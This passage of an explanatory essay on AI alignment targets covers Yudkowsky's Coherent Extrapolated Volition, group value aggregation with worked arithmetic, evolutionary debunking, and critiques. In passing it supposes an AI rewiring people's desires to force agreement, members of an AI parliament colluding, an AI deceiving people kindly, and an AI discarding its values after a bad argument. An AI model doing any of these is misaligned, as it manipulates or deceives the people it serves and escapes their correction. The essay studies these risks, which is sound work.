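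The objection about passivity seems less damaging when idealised values are used as advice. Mara can ask what several better-informed versions of herself would do, and learn a lot from their answers, without believing that one of them has the final say. The objection is more serious for someone who wants an extrapolation to decide for them, since a program that computes their idealised choice can't leave the last step to them.

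### Noticing that the answer was built in

Readers can test a claim about what idealised people would want by changing one thing at a time. The simplest change is to put a different person through the same procedure. Brandt argued that people who had undergone cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, this choice depends mainly on the person having been benevolent to begin with. If someone without benevolence would choose differently after the same process, the facts learned during it did not produce the benevolent person's altruism.

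If a contented egoist and a saint both come out of a procedure with a weight of 1 on everybody, the impartiality probably came from the procedure, perhaps from a rule that designers must phrase every question without the word "me". There may be a good argument for that rule, but it has to be an argument for impartiality, and the designers can't use the result as further support for impartiality.

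The choice of virtues for the idealised person also needs scrutiny, because it can affect what she values. If the designers give Mara more empathy, she will probably move towards the stranger, but if they make her calmer, she may not. Carlsmith asks why a person should decide when calm rather than when emotional, and what can count as a "bias" in someone's values if there is no independent truth about what to value.

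It also helps to check whether the designers have examined both sides. Someone who traces Mara's self-concern to natural selection, but never asks where her sympathy or her liking for simple principles came from, has tested only her self-concern. The procedure Mara used to revise her belief about buying suits gave a different answer once she traced the opposing belief.

Finally, a reader can ask whether the designers would think the procedure was wrong if it recommended the opposite. If so, they are relying on a judgement about the case itself, which can be reasonable. Carlsmith thinks a person may reject a method of reflection because it would make her give up something she cherishes, and Mara might reject any method that left her indifferent to her child. But she would then be using her love for the child to choose the method, so she couldn't also cite the method's approval as a reason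 to keep loving the child.

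## Extrapolating many people at once

Mara and Ahmed each put a weight of 1 on themselves. Even if both knew everything, they might still want different people to have the only tablet. Extrapolating a whole population therefore requires a way to combine people's values as well as a way to idealise each person's. The best-known proposal that includes both is CEV. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal to give a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), if somebody works out how to do so reliably.

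### The clauses of the definition

A person's "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, can differ from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity, and its definition has eight clauses.

| Clause | What it asks the AI to do |
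|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes |
| "thought faster" | Allow for better solutions that people would find with more time or ability |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Take account of how people would like to change themselves |
| "had grown up farther together" | Model people influencing one another, not each person alone in a padded cell |
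| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where nobody can predict what people would decide |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act on wishes that enough people share strongly enough |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only the desires a person would want counted |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the result rewrite or replace the procedure |

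The clause about the people we wished we were separates a person's volition from her present desires more than any other does. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve is dangerous. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his actual motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition because a Fred who had overcome his hatred would be horrified by it. The same clause would reduce Mara's self-concern if she wished she were less selfish. It would not by itself change a contented egoist, because he has no such wish.

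The last clause makes CEV a starting point. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want instead. If they would want no extrapolation, the AI should replace itself or shut down. He was tentative about the proposal and wrote that he might scrap it in 2005.

### What it takes for wishes to cohere

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a mild and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but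 not to make people fill their lives with cheesecake. Later in the paper he made these rules optional, because a permanent requirement to compromise could make a bad procedure too hard to replace.

An AI could also produce agreement by changing people. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a machine whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Since people's desires conflict, the machine might do best by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Yudkowsky rules out forcing agreement this way and says the AI should report failure if humanity turns out to want nothing in common.

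He expected some agreement because he thought that people's love for others would reinforce each other's wishes, while their hatreds would conflict. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes supported each other, whereas Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Ordinary self-concern is neither love nor hatred of others, and its effect depends on how the designers combine people's values.

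Suppose ten people each give a weight of 1 to their own welfare and 0.02 to each other person's, and they have 100 units to divide. Someone who receives s units gives the division a score of s + 0.02(100 − s), or 0.98s + 2.

| Division | Score of each person with a share | Score of each person without one |
|---|---|---|
| One person takes everything | 100 | 2 |
| Six people share equally | 18.3 | 2 |
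| All ten share equally | 11.8 | None left out |

If one person tries to take everything, the other nine would rather share equally, although none of them is impartial. Each of the ten would most like to have all 100 units, but nobody else supports that outcome. The nine's preference for sharing depends little on sympathy, since even if everyone's weight on others were 0, each of them would still prefer 10 units to 0.

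But a bare majority would not settle on equal shares, because any six people could raise their own scores from 11.8 to 18.3 by voting to divide everything among themselves. Adding up the scores doesn't favour equal shares either. Every division in the table totals 118, because each unit is worth 1 to whoever receives it and 0.02 to each of the other nine.

Yudkowsky's way of handling selfish claims would help here. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks what policy other people would recommend for dealing with Dennis, and says he will delete each adviser's own name from the advice. Without names, "I take everything" becomes "someone takes everything", which gives each of the ten people a one-in-ten chance of being that person. Each person's expected score is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2, or 11.8, the same as for equal shares, so anyone who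 would rather not gamble with their welfare will choose to share.

The impartiality here comes from deleting the names, so that step needs its own argument. Yudkowsky argues that the programmers have no special right to decide, and that people have less reason to fight over a project that treats them equally. This is a good argument for including everyone who might object, but a weaker one for including anyone who can't object.

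### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would be kind after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer do whatever they liked with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because such a rule wouldn't harm any selfish voter. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20% from the next version of the procedure.

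He accepts that CEV doesn't prevent this. A built-in bill of rights would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone else, and he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. But the programmers may decline to run the AI. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer is no, they could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them at most three attempts, since they could otherwise keep trying until they got the future they personally wanted.

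Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page with a note by Yudkowsky, suggests a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated selves can approve or reject the first result but can't edit it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out whatever parts of people's decision-making would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated selves vote on this result too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

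People who would have ignored everyone else can hardly complain about being ignored. But Mara is hard to classify. With unchecked power, she would still give up 1 unit so that a stranger could have 100, but she would not give up 10. The safeguard also gives a few contributors a veto, so the treatment of any tortured beings would depend on how sympathetic those contributors are.

Arbital's page draws on a different way of combining people, Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain over what to do. In the original version, if they can't agree, one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule rewards cruelty if a few people truly want everyone else to suffer. Suppose 99 people out of 100 would create a heaven worth 1 to each of the 99, and the last would create a hell worth −100 to each of them. If bargaining fails, each of the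 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would therefore accept a deal that gave the cruel person the entire future and left them with nothing, because getting nothing has a value of 0.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this problem is reason enough not to use the random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, the problem went unnoticed for many years. The problem also limits Yudkowsky's claim about love and hatred. Opposed hatreds may cancel when the AI counts wishes for and against, but in bargaining, a sincere wish to hurt people can work like a threat.

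### Who has a vote

Both versions of CEV start from the people now alive. Yudkowsky includes infants, but he doesn't want the AI to extrapolate each infant separately and obey the result. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, so that procedure could turn infants into a strange kind of superintelligent baby. He would let humanity's combined volition decide what infants should grow into and whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

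Arbital's page gives two reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated selves can choose to protect or include them. Animals might also have alarming wishes once extrapolated, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. Both reasons, as the page acknowledges, would equally support extrapolating only the project's contributors and leaving out the rest of humanity. It therefore relies on a political difference, which is that other people can support, oppose or become angry about the project, whereas other mammals, beings on other planets and the dead can't. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes have no political influence either, but the page includes them because they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead.

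One reader replies that this boundary is less natural than it looks. People could argue for giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, weighting people by their present influence, or including future generations. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal votes are also an odd way to win over researchers, investors and regulators, who would lose most of their influence.

Arbital's page also predicts that a small group of animal advocates would be enough to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a minority that strongly objected should prevail. This seems reasonable where people would give up little to protect animals, but it applies less to cases where everybody would have to give something up to help an outsider.

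### How much an outsider has to gain

Suppose the ten people can each give up 1 unit to help somebody outside the group, whom each of them also weights at 0.02. Each person counts her own loss as 1 and the other nine losses as 0.02 each, for a total of 1.18. She agrees only if 0.02 times the outsider's gain exceeds that total, so the outsider must gain more than 59 units. An impartial person would agree if the outsider gained more than 10 units, because the group gives up 10 in total.

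People in the group could agree to help one another even if they had no sympathy. If each of them gives up 1 unit and receives 3 from somebody else, everyone comes out 2 units ahead. The outsider has nothing to offer in return and is not in the lottery, so they would help him only out of sympathy. If they gave him a weight of 0.002, he would have to gain more than 590 units for them to agree to help, and if they gave him a weight of 0, no gain would be enough.

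The threshold changes again if the others can make one person bear the whole loss. Suppose the question is whether Mara alone should give up 1 unit. The other nine are partial towards themselves, but each gives Mara and the outsider the same weight, so they all approve if the outsider gains more than 1 unit. Mara approves only if the outsider gains more than 50.

The threshold also depends on the size of the group. With n people, each person counts the loss as 1 + 0.02(n − 1), and dividing that by 0.02 gives a threshold of n + 49. For ten people, the threshold is 59, nearly six times the impartial threshold of 10. For eight billion people, it is only 49 units above the impartial threshold of eight billion, so self-concern has almost no effect. The result then depends on how much weight people give an outsider relative to a stranger inside the group. If they give the outsider a tenth of the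 weight, he must gain about ten times as much. These calculations assume that concern for strangers grows in proportion to their number, which may not be true of real people.

Errors of sympathy therefore matter most for those outside the group. The "knew more" clause would correct a failure to notice that a fish or a machine can feel. But if people already believe an outsider is suffering and don't care, the clause won't lower their threshold for sympathy.

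### Where evolutionary debunking enters

Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for choosing the values an AI should act on. They identify four places where such an argument could change the result of a procedure such as CEV, which derives values for an AI from people's preferences.

If people would give up a preference after learning how it evolved, different preferences would go into the procedure. For example, if everyone in the group came to give everyone else a weight of 1, the outsider's threshold would fall from 59 to 10.

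A debunking argument could also change whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might exclude people whose preferences rest on a debunked hostility to other groups. An argument might also bring in those who had been excluded, for example if people exclude digital minds only because of the kinds of partner their ancestors could cooperate with. Giving the outsider a vote can make as much difference as making everyone impartial. If the AI adds up all eleven scores, a unit of anyone's welfare counts for 1.2, and the total rises whenever the outsider gains more than 10 units, although nobody's values have changed. Excluding people is riskier, since selection presumably gave everyone some preference for their own group, and a rule applied consistently might exclude everyone.

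The same challenge applies to the procedure. Ideas about fairness may have spread because they helped people cooperate, just as dividing a catch equally helps a hunter keep partners. Someone who doubts those ideas for this reason may also doubt that equal votes are fair. Debunking could also affect the limits on what the procedure may produce. If it undermined the belief that humans matter more than other species, designers might require the outcome to respect animals and AIs, whatever the voters wanted.

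These four changes affect democracy differently. Changing the inputs leaves the decision with the people whose values are being extrapolated. A fixed limit overrules them, so it needs a justification that would be true even if they rejected it. Debunking arguments threaten this kind of independent moral claim most.

### Why a view based on attitudes doesn't escape

Dale and Saad argue that a designer cannot avoid all this just by denying that there are independent truths about value. The claim that values depend on attitudes is itself usually taken to be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so selection might have distorted people's judgement of that claim too. This seems the weaker of their arguments, because it is hard to see why an ancestor's view on whether values depend on attitudes would have affected how many children she had.

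Their other argument applies directly to CEV. Suppose that what is right depends on which beliefs would survive fully informed reflection, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If learning how that belief evolved would lead her to drop it, then evidence about its evolution is evidence that the belief is false. A fully informed Mara would know her evolutionary history, so extrapolating her values would expose them to debunking arguments, and the result would depend partly on how she responded.

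Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* answers a related worry, that if a pill would make Mara want to commit murder, murder would become right for her once she took it. The theory fixes the meaning of "right" by extrapolating the mind she actually has, so if she took the pill, she would just want something other than what is right. This doesn't settle whether natural selection had already acted on her values like such a pill before she was born.

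### A parliament of AIs

An AI that reasons well will also encounter debunking arguments. Dale and Saad think it would be safer for it to change its values too little than too much, since a bad response could make a safe AI dangerous but a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. For example, an AI might learn to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribalism, and then also reject the importance of friends and family. It might even reject its own values because humans chose them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that present AI systems have only "acquired preferences", because natural selection hasn't shaped them to survive and reproduce. But if AI systems acquire those preferences by imitating human judgements, selection has still influenced the preferences indirectly.

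Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member might not mislead the others, so a bad argument would usually lead to inaction, which people could correct later by updating the members. They suggest a small test in which three copies of the language model GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a defender of moral rules and a follower of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If all three voted yes, this version of the parliament would be unsafe.

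Much depends on how different the members are. Suppose each of three members wrongly approves a harmful action 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve in 0.1³, or 0.1%, of cases. But if half of each member's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they all approve at least 5% of the time. Copies of a single model with different instructions may well share such flaws. Letting the members debate could make their reasons easier for people to follow, but it could also lead to groupthink or collusion.

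A larger parliament blocks more harmful actions but also more good ones. If each member approves a good action 90% of the time, independently of the others, three members will all approve it 73% of the time and ten only 35%. Dale and Saad accept that the approach suits neither combat nor motorway driving, where doing nothing can be disastrous, and that nobody knows how well it would handle problems other than debunking. If people's present values neglect an outsider who is already suffering, a parliament that rarely acts will also usually let the suffering continue.

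### Recent doubts about extrapolating at all

Several recent works question whether designers should aim at extrapolated human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems can be aligned to human values at all, since nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) examines the common assumption that people's preferences are concrete expressions of their values. Mara's weights, for example, describe what she would choose, but she may also value a kind of fairness that her choices don't show. CEV partly allows for this by taking into account the person she wishes she were.

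Another objection is that humanity has no shared values to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the detailed and particular moralities of their own cultures, and doesn't find the idea of a hidden common goal very useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) similarly criticises CEV for treating moral progress as getting closer to something "true and deep". Yudkowsky did allow that humanity might want nothing in common, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. But the objection applies despite his doubts, because CEV still gives an idealised agreement authority over what people with different moralities now want, even if nobody ever finds out what the agreement is.

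*Positive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes aiming for human flourishing throughout the development and use of AI, with many people pursuing different goals, and without assuming that their flourishing leads to a single endpoint. Designers then don't have to predict what billions of idealised people would want, but they still have to decide whose flourishing counts when goals conflict.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) favours idealised wishes over actual ones, as CEV does, but objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because it defines even correctness by what people would want. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. This standard would stop an AI from deceiving people even if idealised humans would approve of some kindly deception, in which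 case an AI following CEV would deceive them. Designers could also check a system's accuracy today, whereas nobody can check an extrapolation of humanity's wishes.

That is a practical advantage, but the minimum does little to help the outsider. An AI could be accurate, honest, competent and law-abiding while ignoring an animal that no law protected. Beyond the minimum, *Position* defers to people's plural values, so the animal would still depend on how much those people cared about it.
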